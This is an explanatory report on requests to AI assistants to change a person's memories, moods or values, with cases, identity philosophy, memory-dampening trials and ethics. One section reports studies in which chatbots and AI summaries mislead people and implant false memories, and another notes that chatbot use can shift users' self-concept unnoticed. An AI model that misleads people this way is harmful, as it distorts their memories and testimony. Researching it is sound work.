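# When a person asks an AI assistant to alter their own memories, mood, abilities or values

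## Requests to change oneself and the ideas needed to judge them

When people ask an AI assistant to help them change their own memories, moods, abilities or values, the change may also alter the person who has to judge whether it was a good idea. Medical ethicists and philosophers of personal identity have long discussed this problem. Three invented cases show the range of these requests.

A man who survived an assault two years ago still relives it most nights. He wants the memory to stop hurting, but he does not want to forget what happened. A lawyer has worked eighty-hour weeks since she qualified. She asks for help losing her ambition because she suspects she would be happier not wanting a partnership than getting or missing one. A religious believer whose doubts return every few months asks for certainty that no argument could shake.

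Each of these people wants a change that may be identity-altering. An identity-altering change is a change to memory, mood, ability or values large enough to alter how the person judges the change itself. The earlier self is the human being before the change, and the later self is the same human being after it. These labels do not assume that there are two people.

### What an assistant can do now

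An assistant could act on these requests in four ways: persuading or coaching the person through conversation, running a structured program or app such as a course of daily exercises, arranging a drug or medical procedure, or adjusting a device connected to the brain.

People already widely use conversation with AI to change themselves. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a review by researchers at Google, describe people using chatbots to explore, experiment with and shape their identities. They also cite evidence that long use can shift a user's self-concept towards the chatbot's personality traits without the user noticing, so a person can change in this way without having asked to. The reviewers acknowledge that people encounter AI alongside many other influences, which makes it hard to establish how often this happens. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026),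 a review of 102 papers on human-computer interaction, sorts the risks raised by researchers into four areas: agency, identity and authorship, relationships, and the making of meaning. It pools simple rule-based chatbots with current language models, so it is more useful for identifying concerns than for measuring effects.

Utah has a state office that can relax rules for companies testing AI products. According to the National Law Review, the office has made an agreement with ElizaChat over a mental health app that schools can offer teenagers. Unlike open conversation, such an app has many steps that are fixed in advance, and a regulator can inspect them before anyone uses it.

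The same office has gone further with drugs. In January 2026, a chatbot made by the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in Utah. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that human doctors still reviewed every order, although the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Eleven members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for a halt, but state officials declined. A second company, Legion Health, plans a pilot for psychiatric drugs by the end of 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, describes its terms. Patients must opt in, be stable on a drug a doctor has already prescribed, and want the same dose. The pilot covers common treatments for depression and anxiety but excludes controlled drugs. A clinician will check each of the first 250 requests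 before the renewal goes through. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes its agreements as twelve-month tests that do not imply endorsement.

Legion's system is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose, so it could only prolong a change of mood that a doctor had started. A general assistant can still informally help a person arrange treatment by explaining what a drug does, finding a clinic, or drafting a message to request an appointment.

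Devices that adjust themselves also exist, mostly for movement disorders. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes that deliver current to a chosen region of the brain. *Developing adaptive deep brain stimulation to treat Parkinson's* (Hannon, 2026) traces twenty years of work on an adaptive version, which reads brain signals and varies the current in response. Newronika (2026), a company in Milan, announced in July that the latest version of its adaptive system had received the CE mark, which permits sale in Europe.

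The evidence for mood is much thinner. In November 2026 a team at Zhejiang University in China presented DeepAxtiv, an implant for depression that has not responded to other treatment. According to Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026), the team reported remission in five of six patients, with effects appearing within one to eight weeks, but had no control group and had published no paper. The Chinese business reporter 邹 (2026), in *治疗难治性抑郁症，浙大脑机接口研究团队有了新突破*, compares the result with averages for conventional deep brain stimulation, where about 41% of patients reach remission, often after a year or two. Six patients are too few to support that comparison, since one different outcome would change the remission rate by 17 percentage points. Miao's review of self-adjusting stimulators, *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (2026), classes their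 use in healthy people who want sharper minds as exploratory. In all these systems a dedicated control program responds to signals from the brain, so an assistant that retuned an implant because its user typed "make me care less about work" is best treated as hypothetical.

### Four features of a request

The four things to know about any request are its route, its target, how reversible the change is, and how far the change would alter the person's judgement of the result.

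| Request | Target | Possible routes | Reversibility | Effect on later judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a memory hurting | The emotional force of one memory | Conversation, a structured program, medical treatment | Depends on the method | Limited: he keeps the facts, though the assault may come to seem less grave |
| Lose ambition | A motive that organises much of her life | Coaching now; a drug or device in principle | Perhaps possible, but she may no longer want it | Large: her ambition would have supplied most of the objections |
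| Gain unshakeable certainty | The way he responds to reasons | Coaching could push him that way; no known method guarantees it | He is asking for a change that will not reverse | Complete, on this one subject |

Reversibility depends on whether a change can technically be undone, as when a drug wears off or a device can be switched off, and on whether the later self would ever choose to undo it. The lawyer might take a pill whose effects fade in a week and keep taking it for thirty years, because the person who decides each week whether to continue is the person on the pill.

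These requests differ from ordinary risky choices because the change also affects how the person judges the result. Someone who has a knee operation takes a risk, but afterwards she judges the knee by much the same standards as before, and if it hurts, she will say so. Suppose instead that the lawyer reports a year later that she is delighted with her quieter life. Her delight is some evidence that she is better off, but a successful treatment would produce it whether or not she had lost something worth keeping, so it counts for less than the report on the knee. Regret is weaker evidence too, because a treatment that left her gloomy would make her gloomy about the treatment as well.

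Marriage, migration and a good education all alter the standards by which people later judge them, so changes that do this are neither rare nor suspect in themselves. Some alter those standards more than others, and a large effect is a reason to look harder at what happened beforehand, when the person could still judge by the old standards.

### Whether the same person survives

A natural worry is that the lawyer without her ambition would be somebody else. The worry runs together several ideas that philosophers keep apart.

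Numerical identity means being one and the same individual over time, and it is all or nothing. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, explains it with billiard balls. Two white balls may be exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If someone paints one of them red, it looks different but is still the same ball. When people say a friend is "no longer the same person" after an accident, they usually mean that he is the same individual with a changed character.

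Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a person at two times. If a woman decides on Monday to apologise to her brother and does so on Tuesday, her intention and her act form one such link. Other links include memories and persisting beliefs, desires and traits. Connectedness comes in degrees. Parfit calls it strong when the number of direct links over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly all actual people.

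Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* illustrates the difference between continuity and connectedness with a case from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid. An old general remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer. The young officer remembered stealing fruit as a boy, but the general has forgotten it. A chain of memories therefore links the general to the boy, though no direct memory does. This is why identity cannot consist in connectedness. If the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, then the general must be the boy, but direct links do not carry over in that way.

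Narrative identity is the life story by which a person understands who they are. In *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, DeGrazia (2005) includes in it a person's central values, implicit autobiography, and attachments to particular people and roles. An adult in a mid-life crisis who asks "Who am I?" knows which individual she is but is no longer sure what matters to her. The lawyer's request directly targets her narrative identity, because she has understood herself since her twenties as someone who wins.

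DeGrazia uses these distinctions against the bioethicist Walter Glannon, who had argued that gene therapy for cognitive or mood disorders would probably alter a person's identity. On a biological account of numerical identity, a human being persists as long as the same organism stays alive, as it does through a change of mood or ability. On a psychological account the person also survives, because she remembers her life before the intervention and keeps most of her intentions and attitudes. DeGrazia finds an equivocation behind much of the alarm about such technologies. The argument is that a technology alters someone's identity, that altering identity is gravely wrong, and that the technology is therefore gravely wrong. The first premise is true only of narrative identity, while the second is obvious only for numerical identity.

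The argument works for all three of the opening requests. It would be weaker for a change that removed most of a person's memories and values at once, because its psychological half relies on their survival. Parfit also describes a narrow version of the psychological account, which requires continuity to have its normal cause. On this version, radical and unwanted changes made by tampering with the brain would break continuity of character, while changes that people deliberately bring about count as normal. A requested change made through an implant is hard to classify because it is deliberate but produced by abnormal means. Parfit prefers wider versions, which accept any reliable cause or any cause at all.

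Settling the metaphysics of personal identity would not settle what to do. Parfit imagines surgeons transplanting each half of a person's brain into a different body, so that both resulting people have the original person's memories and character. One individual cannot be identical with two, so the original person is neither of them. Yet it would be odd for that person to feel no special concern for either. Parfit concludes that continuity and connectedness matter in survival, and that identity as such does not. He also remarks that he would rather suffer amnesia than have surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character, which suggests that people can have a lot at stake in a change they would survive. A later textbook chapter, *Personal Identity Theory*, concludes by a different argument that the plausible accounts of numerical identity have few far-reaching implications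 for bioethics.

If anything, assuming that the person remains numerically the same makes the problem harder. If the later self were a different human being, the earlier self would have no more right to remake her than a neighbour. Because they are the same person, the wish to lose the ambition and any later wish to have it back are both hers, and identity gives no reason to rank one above the other.

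### Preferences about preferences, and consent

DeGrazia asks what could be wrong with changing someone's narrative identity if she autonomously consents. This makes her consent, and exactly what she wants, very important.

The lawyer's desire for a partnership is a first-order preference. Her desire to stop wanting it is a second-order preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have. The distinction comes from a 1971 paper by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, and course notes from Pomona College collect his definitions. Frankfurt gives special attention to cases in which a person wants a particular desire to move them to act. A doctor might want to feel an addict's craving in order to understand patients, but not want the craving to lead to taking the drug. An unwilling addict does take the drug, but wishes the craving did not move him to act. In Frankfurt's view, this addict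 can meaningfully regard the craving as a force other than his own, and his will is not free because freedom of the will means having the will one wants.

This seems to favour helping the lawyer, who says she is ruled by a motive she disowns. But a treatment could bring her into harmony with herself by removing either the ambition or her objection to it. The Pomona notes ask whether it matters how the harmony comes about, and whether second-order desires are always what a person really wants. If her wish to be rid of the ambition comes from exhaustion, or from a husband who resents her success, the ambition may be more her own than the wish. Tests of legitimate value change are meant to separate such cases by whether the process leaves the person's own agency intact.

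Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. A person's capacity can vary between decisions and over time. The man who survived the assault may be unable to weigh a treatment during a flashback at night but fully able to do so the next morning. Informed consent is the voluntary agreement of someone who has capacity and understands what the intervention involves, its main risks and the alternatives. The lawyer gives informed consent if she learns that a drug may also dull her interest in friends and music, hears what else she could try, and agrees without pressure from her family or her firm.

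Both ideas work well for a knee operation. They work less well when the relevant information includes what it will be like to have different values. Such a change may be a transformative experience, one that teaches a person something nobody could know beforehand and also changes their core preferences. The believer's case raises a different problem, because he may understand his request perfectly, but granting it would end his capacity to reconsider it.

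An assistant that receives such a request needs to answer three questions. Does the earlier self's consent bind the later self? If the two disagree, whose wishes should the assistant serve? Should it refuse the change, or at least slow it down?

The middle question is especially awkward for AI systems, because their developers commonly train them to satisfy the preferences people express. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note that it is unclear what aligning a system with a person means once that person's preferences change. They propose aligning it with the standard of a good assistant instead. Suppose the lawyer, before starting, tells her assistant to ask her in a year whether she misses the old life and to take the answer seriously. A year later she tells it to drop the subject. A good assistant would have to know which of her two instructions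 to follow.

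## How memories can be weakened, altered or falsified

The man who survived an assault wants the memory to stop hurting. He is asking for what researchers call memory dampening, which means weakening a memory's emotional force or intrusiveness while leaving the facts in place. Researchers have tried to do this with a common heart drug and with the computer game Tetris. Both methods are based on the same theory of what happens in the brain when someone remembers.

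### Recall and restorage

A new memory is fragile for some hours, until the neurons that hold it have made the proteins that stabilise it. This process is called consolidation. According to the theory of reconsolidation, a consolidated memory, which neuroscientists long assumed was fixed, can become fragile again. When a reminder brings the memory to mind, the stored trace becomes unstable within minutes, and the brain needs new proteins to store it again. Steenen, Su and colleagues (2022), in *Perioperative Propranolol Against Dental Anxiety*, expect reconsolidation to begin 3 to 10 minutes after recall and to last about two to six hours. Afterwards the memory may be unchanged, stronger or weaker, as Astill Wright, Horstmann and colleagues (2021) explain in *Consolidation/reconsolidation therapies for the prevention and treatment of PTSD and re-experiencing*.

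The heart drug propranolol blocks receptors for noradrenaline, a chemical that the body releases under stress. Noradrenaline helps the amygdala, a part of the brain central to fear, store the emotional side of an experience. If propranolol is active while the brain is storing the memory again, the person should later feel less fear when recalling the event but still remember the facts.

Tetris acts on the mental picture. Someone who pictures the assault and then plays the game has to keep rotating shapes mentally, and these compete with the picture for the same limited capacity. The brain should then store a fainter picture that is less likely to come back involuntarily. In the first hours after a trauma, the drug or the game could act on consolidation instead.

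Exposure therapy is thought to work differently, through extinction. The patient learns that a reminder is now safe, but the old fear survives and can return. Reconsolidation interests researchers because it might change the old memory itself. The reminder has to be right, though, because one that is too slight may leave the memory stable and a long one may start extinction.

Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux reported the founding experiment on disrupting recalled memories in 2000. They taught rats to fear a tone by pairing it with an electric shock. A day later they played the tone once and injected anisomycin, which stops cells making proteins, into the amygdala. When they played the tone again the next day, these rats froze far less than untreated ones. Rats that received the drug without hearing the tone kept their fear, as did rats injected six hours after hearing it. Anisomycin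 is toxic to humans, so researchers could not test it on patients.

In 2009 Merel Kindt, Marieke Soeter and Bram Vervliet published a human version with propranolol. Volunteers learned to expect a mild shock when they saw a particular picture of a spider. The next day they took propranolol or a placebo and saw the picture once more. On the third day, the propranolol group no longer startled more strongly at that picture, even after some reminder shocks. They had lost the fear but still knew that the picture predicted a shock, which is the kind of result the man hopes for.

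Later attempts often failed. Kindt's own group could not reproduce the effect in an experiment published in 2014. Anastasia Chalkia and colleagues reported in 2019 that propranolol reduced people's fear responses only temporarily. In 2021 Laura Luyten and colleagues described experiments in which rats kept their fear after recall combined with propranolol, anisomycin or other drugs, although they injected the drugs into the body and not directly into the amygdala.

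Defenders of the theory can reply that the memories in these experiments never became unstable, and they may be right. But Astill Wright and colleagues point out that nobody can directly measure whether a memory has become unstable in a living person. Defenders can therefore always blame a failure on the reminder, while still counting successes as evidence for the theory. For someone deciding on a treatment, it is more useful to know whether patients get better.

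### Propranolol in trauma patients

Doctors first gave propranolol soon after a trauma to try to prevent post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol in the prevention and treatment*, describe a trial led by Roger Pitman in which emergency patients took their first dose within six hours of the trauma and continued for ten days at full dose. A month later, 1 of 10 patients on propranolol had PTSD, against 6 of 20 on placebo. By three months the gap had nearly closed, at 1 of 11 against 2 of 15. In a later emergency-department trial, researchers reported a benefit only when they looked back at patients who had taken their pills reliably. Those patients had a calmer bodily reaction to a script describing the trauma.

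The 2021 meta-analysis by Astill Wright and colleagues pooled three prevention trials with a total of 80 people. The risk of PTSD with propranolol was 0.75 times the risk with placebo (95% confidence interval 0.31 to 1.83). The data are therefore compatible with either a large reduction or a large increase in risk.

Prevention comes too late for a man assaulted two years ago. The trials closer to his case combine propranolol with deliberate recall. Alain Brunet and colleagues gave 60 adults with long-standing PTSD either propranolol or a placebo about 90 minutes before they recalled their trauma, once a week for up to six weeks. The propranolol group improved more, and its symptoms were still lower six months later. Pascal Roullet and colleagues then treated 66 adults on much the same schedule. Both groups improved, with no significant difference during treatment, but afterwards the propranolol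 group kept improving while the placebo group got worse.

The results may be mixed partly because the placebo patients also recalled their trauma six times with a professional present. Repeated recall resembles exposure therapy, an effective treatment for PTSD, so the drug had to improve on a treatment that already worked.

The two meta-analyses reach different conclusions. Astill Wright and colleagues found no effect of propranolol plus recall, but could pool only two trials with 78 people in total. The standardised mean difference, which is the gap between groups measured in standard deviations, was 0.32, slightly against the drug, with an interval from −0.93 to 1.56. The two trials also made different comparisons. Brunet's tested propranolol against a placebo over six sessions. The other, with 18 people and a single session, gave everyone propranolol and compared recall with no recall.

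Li and colleagues pooled seven trials with 251 people and found a relative risk of 0.65 in favour of propranolol, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.93. This apparent benefit is an average across trials of prevention within hours of a trauma and trials of treatment for PTSD that had lasted months or years. The comparisons also differed. Most of the trials used a placebo, one gave its control group no medication, and one in Nepal compared propranolol with the antidepressant paroxetine. The average therefore does not correspond to any decision that a patient faces. Li and colleagues suggest that the weight of Brunet's sample may explain why they disagree with earlier reviews.

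The trial by Steenen and colleagues tested the same idea on another fear. They gave people who dreaded dental extractions 120 mg of propranolol or a placebo around an extraction, and asked them beforehand to recall the event behind their fear. Of the 52 people who entered the trial, 36 finished it. A month later, anxiety scores had fallen from 32.1 to 29.1 with propranolol and from 31.6 to 27.1 with placebo. The placebo group improved slightly more, but the difference was not significant. The drug had reached the body, because it slowed patients' hearts by about 20 beats a minute. But extraction is itself frightening, and having one soon after recall may have interfered with any weakening of the old memory.

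Propranolol with recall may help some people with PTSD, but the evidence does not yet show that it works better than recall alone. In their 2021 review, Astill Wright and colleagues also warn against judging the theory by its most favourable result. They found a very large average effect of −1.42 across all the treatments that claimed to work through reconsolidation, but nearly all of it came from four small trials of a talking treatment called Reconsolidation of Traumatic Memories. In this treatment, patients imagine the trauma as a black-and-white film seen from outside, then run it quickly backwards. The trials compared treatment with a waiting list, measured results after two weeks, and had a high risk of bias. Without them, the average effect shrank to −0.26, and the confidence interval included zero.

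### Tetris and intrusive memories

The evidence for the competing task is better. *A digital imagery-competing task intervention for stopping intrusive memories* (Beckenstrom, Bonsall and colleagues, *The Lancet Psychiatry*, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 99 staff of Britain's National Health Service who had worked where COVID-19 patients were admitted and still had intrusive memories of traumatic events there, most often patients' deaths. Participants recorded a median of ten intrusive memories in a diary they kept for the week before treatment. For two-thirds of them, the trauma was more than three months old.

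The researchers assigned 40 people to the task, 39 to a music-listening group and 20 to usual care. The task group began with a one-hour video call in which a trained guide, who did not need a mental health qualification, took them through the website and the instructions. Participants listed their intrusive memories, chose one and brought it briefly to mind, without having to describe the trauma in detail. They then learned to plan moves by rotating the blocks mentally, and played Tetris for 20 minutes. Afterwards they could repeat the exercise alone whenever they liked, one memory at a time, and did so about seven times on average over 24 weeks. The music group had a call of the same length, heard a podcast about Mozart and listened to one of his string duos for 20 minutes.

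| | Tetris task | Music | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 40 | 39 | 20 |
| Median intrusive memories in week 4 | 0.5 (26 people) | 5 (31 people) | 5 (19 people) |
| Median in week 12 | 0 (23 people) | 4.5 (26 people) | 3 (19 people) |
| Median in week 24 | 0 (25 people) | 3 (24 people) | 3 (19 people) |

After adjusting for the baseline week, Beckenstrom and colleagues estimated 72% fewer intrusive memories with the task than with music at week 4. The data were 114 times more probable if the task reduced intrusions than if it made no difference (a Bayes factor of 114). PTSD symptoms also fell further with the task than with music, and the task caused no detectable harm beyond the burden of keeping a diary. A placebo effect is unlikely to explain these results, because participants rated the music as the more credible treatment before they began.

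The main weakness is missing data. Of the 40 people assigned to the task, 14 supplied no diary for week 4, compared with one person in usual care. If all 14 had done badly, the median for the full group would have been at least 5, no better than usual care. That is the worst case, and the researchers found no sign that people's initial characteristics predicted who dropped out. But the contrast between medians of 0.5 and 5 describes only the people who stayed.

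The same problem affects the trial's finding that 28 participants in the task group, or 70%, were free of intrusive memories by week 24. Only 25 of the group's 40 participants supplied counts that week. The 70% is a probability from a statistical model, and the 28 comes from applying it to all 40. The researchers had also planned for 150 participants but stopped early once the benefit passed a preset threshold, which tends to exaggerate the size of an effect. The company that makes the website sponsored the trial and employed several of the researchers. Emily Holmes, who developed the task, has founded a company in the field.

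*Visuospatial imagery-competing task interventions for reducing intrusive memories following real-world trauma* (Allahim, Alsallal and colleagues, 2026), an outside review, pooled five other trials in October, with 359 people. The task reduced intrusive memories by an average of 6.98 a week (interval 4.13 to 9.84). The Lancet Psychiatry trial was not in the pool because its statistics took a different form, so the two results support each other to some extent. The reviewers rated the certainty of this finding as moderate. They judged two of the five trials to be at high risk of bias, had some concerns about two more, and called for larger independent trials.

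The average reduction of seven intrusions a week may overstate what a typical person gains, because a few people with very many intrusions raise the means. In the largest of the five pooled trials, the means were 3.4 with the task and 12.4 without it, a difference of nine, while the medians were 1 and 5, a difference of four. Three of the trials also treated people within hours or days of the trauma, so their results are relevant to consolidation but provide little evidence about a two-year-old memory.

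A trial with older memories found no benefit from playing Tetris. Allahim and colleagues report that Kehyayan and colleagues treated 38 patients whose traumas had happened nearly 14 years earlier on average. Each patient wrote about one intrusive memory and then played Tetris, wrote about another and then read an article on postage stamps, and left a third untreated. Intrusions fell by 5.0% for the Tetris memory, 4.7% for the postage-stamp memory and 11.7% for the untreated one. Treating one memory may have affected the others, which would hide a real difference. Old memories may also be harder to change, or one session may be too little for people this ill.

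Freedman and colleagues had 36 accident and emergency patients play a virtual-reality snowball-throwing game and compared them with 41 who did not play. The game produced no benefit after two weeks or six months. It lasted about eight minutes, did not begin with a deliberate reminder and made different mental demands from Tetris, so the result is mainly a reason not to assume that any absorbing game will work.

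It is also unclear how the task works. Allahim and colleagues compared trials that used an explicit reminder with the one pooled trial that did not, and found no clear difference. Van Schie, Kessler and Engelhard (2026), in *Effects on intrusive memories of playing Tetris*, showed 90 students a violent film and then had them play Tetris, play Tetris while holding the worst scene in mind, or sit quietly. The three groups had similar numbers of intrusions over the next week, although the students who recalled the scene while playing found it less vivid and less unpleasant immediately afterwards. The students were healthy and averaged fewer than four intrusions that week, so the game had little to reduce.

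When the man says he wants the memory to stop hurting, he might mean that he wants it to stop coming to him at night, or that he wants it to be less awful when he thinks of it. The Lancet Psychiatry trial mainly measured the first, though its participants also reported less distress from the intrusions that remained. Its main outcomes did not include how accurately people could still describe what had happened. Laboratory studies with films suggest that Tetris can reduce intrusions while leaving deliberate recall intact. That is encouraging for him, but it is not evidence from people with real trauma.

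### Editing memories in mice

Every method used in humans relies on the person to recall the right memory. In mice, neuroscientists can target a memory through the neurons that store it. This group of neurons, called an engram, changes when the animal learns something, and its later activity brings the memory back. Researchers alter a mouse's neurons so that those active during a chosen experience start making a light-sensitive protein. They can then switch on just those neurons by shining light through an optical fibre in the brain.

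In 2009 Jin-Hee Han, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues killed the amygdala neurons that had taken part in storing a fear memory in mice. The mice lost that fear but could still learn new ones, and killing a similar number of other neurons did not remove the fear. In 2013 Steve Ramirez, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues created a false memory. They labelled the neurons that were active while a mouse explored a harmless box, and the next day reactivated them while giving the mouse shocks in a different box. When the mouse returned to the first box it froze, although it had never been shocked there. Tonegawa's laboratory has also changed the emotion attached to a memory, by reactivating the neurons that held a male mouse's memory of a frightening place while he spent time with a female.

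In 2015 Tomás Ryan and colleagues at the same laboratory gave mice a protein-blocking drug just after the mice had learned to fear a box. The mice later behaved as if they had forgotten it, yet they froze when the researchers used light to activate the labelled neurons. Some of the memory had survived, but ordinary reminders could not retrieve it. If the same is true of people, a treatment that appears to delete a memory may only have made it hard to retrieve.

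No comparable method exists for humans. The technique used in mice requires genetic changes to the brain, an implanted light source and a record of which neurons were active when the memory formed or came to mind. Researchers infer a mouse's memory from whether it freezes in a box, whereas a person's memory of an assault can include faces, words, places and what happened in court afterwards. An assistant that could edit one memory through an implant is therefore hypothetical. Brain stimulation intended to improve recall is a separate technology and does not remove chosen memories.

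### How AI output can falsify a memory

Psychologists have known since the 1970s that questions can change the facts a person remembers, without any drug or implant. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) describes an experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer, in which people who had watched a film of a car accident gave different estimates of the speed depending on whether the question used a verb such as "hit" or "contacted". Suggestion can also create memories of whole events that never happened. In a recent repeat of a well-known study, 35% of participants came to report a false memory of getting lost in a shopping mall as a child.

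AI systems can make misleading suggestions fluently and at length. The MIT Media Lab describes an experiment with simulated witness interviews, in which chatbots built on large language models produced over three times as many immediate false memories as a control condition. The chatbots misled participants in 36.4% of their responses. Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports an experiment in which researchers had a chatbot slip small errors into a conversation. People formed more false memories and remembered less of the correct information.

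Altered pictures have a similar effect. *Synthetic Human Memories* reports an experiment in which 200 people saw a set of images and later saw either the same images or versions altered by AI. False recollections were most common among people who saw AI-generated videos made from AI-edited images, and about twice as common as among those who saw the originals again. Someone who asks an assistant to animate an old family photograph could likewise come to remember a false detail, without wanting to change any memory.

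In these experiments the researchers chose the errors. *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Kohno, 2026), a paper from a conference on AI and ethics led by Mattea Sim of Georgetown University, also examined the mistakes that AI systems make unprompted. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), the team asked ChatGPT and Gemini to summarise animated videos of traffic incidents. On average the summaries left out 51.6% of the central events, and 95% did not mention that a car had hit a pedestrian.

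The team then showed 331 people a video in which a red car turned at a junction and hit a pedestrian. Some saw a stop sign there and others a yield sign. Between 24 and 48 hours later, participants read either an accurate summary or one containing false details. Those who read the accurate summary correctly recognised key details 83.6% of the time, compared with 44.8% for those who read the misleading one. It made no difference whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the summary, or how much they trusted AI.

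The systems in the study most often failed by leaving things out, but the memory experiment tested false details. The experiment therefore shows that a wrong AI summary can badly distort what people report, but not that the typical faulty summary distorts it as much. There is also an old dispute about what such errors mean. Some participants may have had a correct memory of the sign and lost it, while others may never have noticed the sign and repeated what they had read. The difference hardly matters to a court, since the testimony is wrong either way, but it matters to the person, who lost a true memory only in the first case.

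Unlike someone who watched a short video of strangers, the man was assaulted himself and has gone over it hundreds of times, so his memory of the central facts is probably harder to change than a memory of which road sign appeared. His memory of peripheral details, such as the order of events or what the attacker wore, is easier to change. If he asks an assistant to turn his notes into a statement for the police, an error stated confidently in the draft could become part of what he remembers. He could record his own account first and check the draft against it.

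How the assistant works may matter too. In *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), people watched a short video of a robbery, then wrote down what they recalled with help from either an ordinary GPT model or one set up to guide them. With the guiding model, people's sense of how clearly they remembered matched their actual recall more closely.

Nobody in these experiments asked for a false memory, but a person might, for example by asking an assistant to help him remember a cruel father as kind. Knowing that a summary came from an AI did not protect participants, but they had no particular reason to think the summary was false. Someone who asks for a comforting falsehood knows from the start that it is false, and none of these experiments measured how long that knowledge would last.

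### Methods compared

The first row of the table assumes that reconsolidation works in patients as the theory predicts.

| Method | What changes | How selectively | How reversibly | Can an assistant deliver it today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propranolol with recall | The fear attached to a memory | Targets the memory the person recalls, though the drug acts on the whole body | The drug wears off quickly, but any weakening of the memory should last | Only indirectly, since a doctor must prescribe it |
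| Tetris after recall | How often a memory intrudes | One recalled image at a time | Benefits lasted 24 weeks in the main trial; the trials did not try to reverse them | Partly. A website can run the task, but in the main trial a human guided the first session |
| Tetris during recall | How vivid and unpleasant an image is, at least for some minutes | One recalled image at a time | Unknown | It could give the instructions, but the evidence comes from students who had watched a film |
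| Engram editing | Fear, emotional tone or content, in mice | Very precisely, by choosing neurons | Switching neurons on with light is temporary; killing them is permanent | No. No human version exists |
| Misleading AI text, images or interviews | Details of what happened | Poorly, since errors can enter anywhere | Uncertain. A correction may not bring back the original detail | Yes, including by accident |

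## The ethics of dampening and erasing memories

Even if a treatment could reliably take the pain out of the man's memory of the assault, he would still have to decide whether to use it. The best-known case against doing so is *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised President George W. Bush. The Council had in mind propranolol, or some stronger successor, taken within hours of a terrible event. The best-known defence is *Therapeutic Forgetting* (2006), in which the law professor Adam Kolber argued that people are entitled to a certain "freedom of memory" and that broad restrictions on dampening would be unjustified.

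### The President's Council and Kolber

The Council worried first about false peace. People want their contentment to come from how their lives are going, and a drug could make them feel content regardless. If a drug took away Lady Macbeth's feelings of guilt, she would still be a murderer.

Kolber replies that trauma also detaches feelings from facts. A survivor who panics when a car door slams is reacting to a danger that is not there, and dampening could bring his reactions closer to his real situation. People also constantly edit their memories without drugs, as the Council admitted. To test whether the real objection is to pills, Kolber imagines a world called Dearth, whose inhabitants suffer less from traumatic memories than humans do. A new drug would make their bad memories as vivid and persistent as ours. Hardly anyone would say they must take it. But if they may refuse a drug to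 avoid painful memories, it is hard to see why humans may not take one for the same reason.

The example shows that an amount of pain isn't right just because it is normal for humans. It is a weaker reply to the case of Lady Macbeth, whose pain is a fitting response to something she did. The man fears a danger that has passed, so the objection that his peace would be false is weak.

The Council's second worry was about truth. It imagined someone who sees a murder, takes the drug, and later remembers the killing without distress. If asked about it, he might say, "Yes, I was there. But it wasn't so terrible." People judge events partly by how they feel when they remember them, so his sense of the wrong might fade along with his pain. Kolber answers that much of what is bad about a trauma is its effect on survivors, so easing their memories makes it less bad. That is true of the harm to the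 witness, but easing his memory does not lessen the harm to the victim. Whether moral judgement fades with distress is an empirical question, but researchers designed the propranolol and Tetris trials to measure symptoms, not moral judgement. Paramedics often grow calmer about fatal accidents without coming to think them trivial, which suggests that distress can fade without moral judgement fading too.

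The third worry was about conscience. A criminal might dull his remorse before the next crime, an army might treat soldiers so that they could kill again, and an attacker might want to dull his victim's sense of injury. Kolber regards these as risks of particular uses, which should be studied and, if necessary, restricted. Armies already heal soldiers' physical wounds, even if doing so makes war seem less horrible. This is a good argument against a general ban.

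Kolber mainly asks what the law should forbid. He points out that worries about false peace concern how well a person lives, and that reasonable disagreement about this makes it a poor basis for prohibition. The man could accept this and still wonder whether the Council had given him good advice.

### Suffering that later acquires meaning

Part of that advice was to wait. The President's Council on Bioethics argued that nobody can know straight after a terrible event whether the memory will ruin a person's life or whether he will "redeem" it by making it part of a life he values. Psychologists call a life story in which something bad leads to something good a redemption sequence. *Disembodied neurorights?* (Guevara and Muñoz, 2026) quotes an argument by Przemysław Zawadzki and Agnieszka Adamczyk that removing or dampening a painful memory might deprive a person of the chance of such a sequence.

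People can draw little good from some experiences. After a plane crashed in San Diego in 1978, desk clerks and baggage handlers were sent to collect the bodies, and many were too distraught to return to work. Kolber doubts that it was their task to turn the experience into something good, since they should never have been sent. He adds that a drug might help someone come to terms with a trauma in two years instead of ten.

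The redemption argument claims that survivors can find meaning in what happened and that they need the pain to do so. Some survivors do find meaning, but those who tell such stories have recovered well enough to tell them, so the stories are a poor guide to a survivor's chances of finding it. The claim about pain has less support. The psychologist Daniel Schacter, whom the Council quotes, thought that drugs like propranolol might help people face a memory or might remove the force that makes them attend to it. To find out which happens more often, researchers would have to follow treated and untreated survivors for years and ask what meaning, if any, they had found in the event.

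Redemption requires knowing what happened. If the man wants to start a support group for victims of assault, he has to know that he was assaulted. It is much less clear that he has to keep having nightmares, so the argument counts more heavily against erasing the memory than against dampening it. The Council's advice to wait is also weaker in his case, because he has already waited two years.

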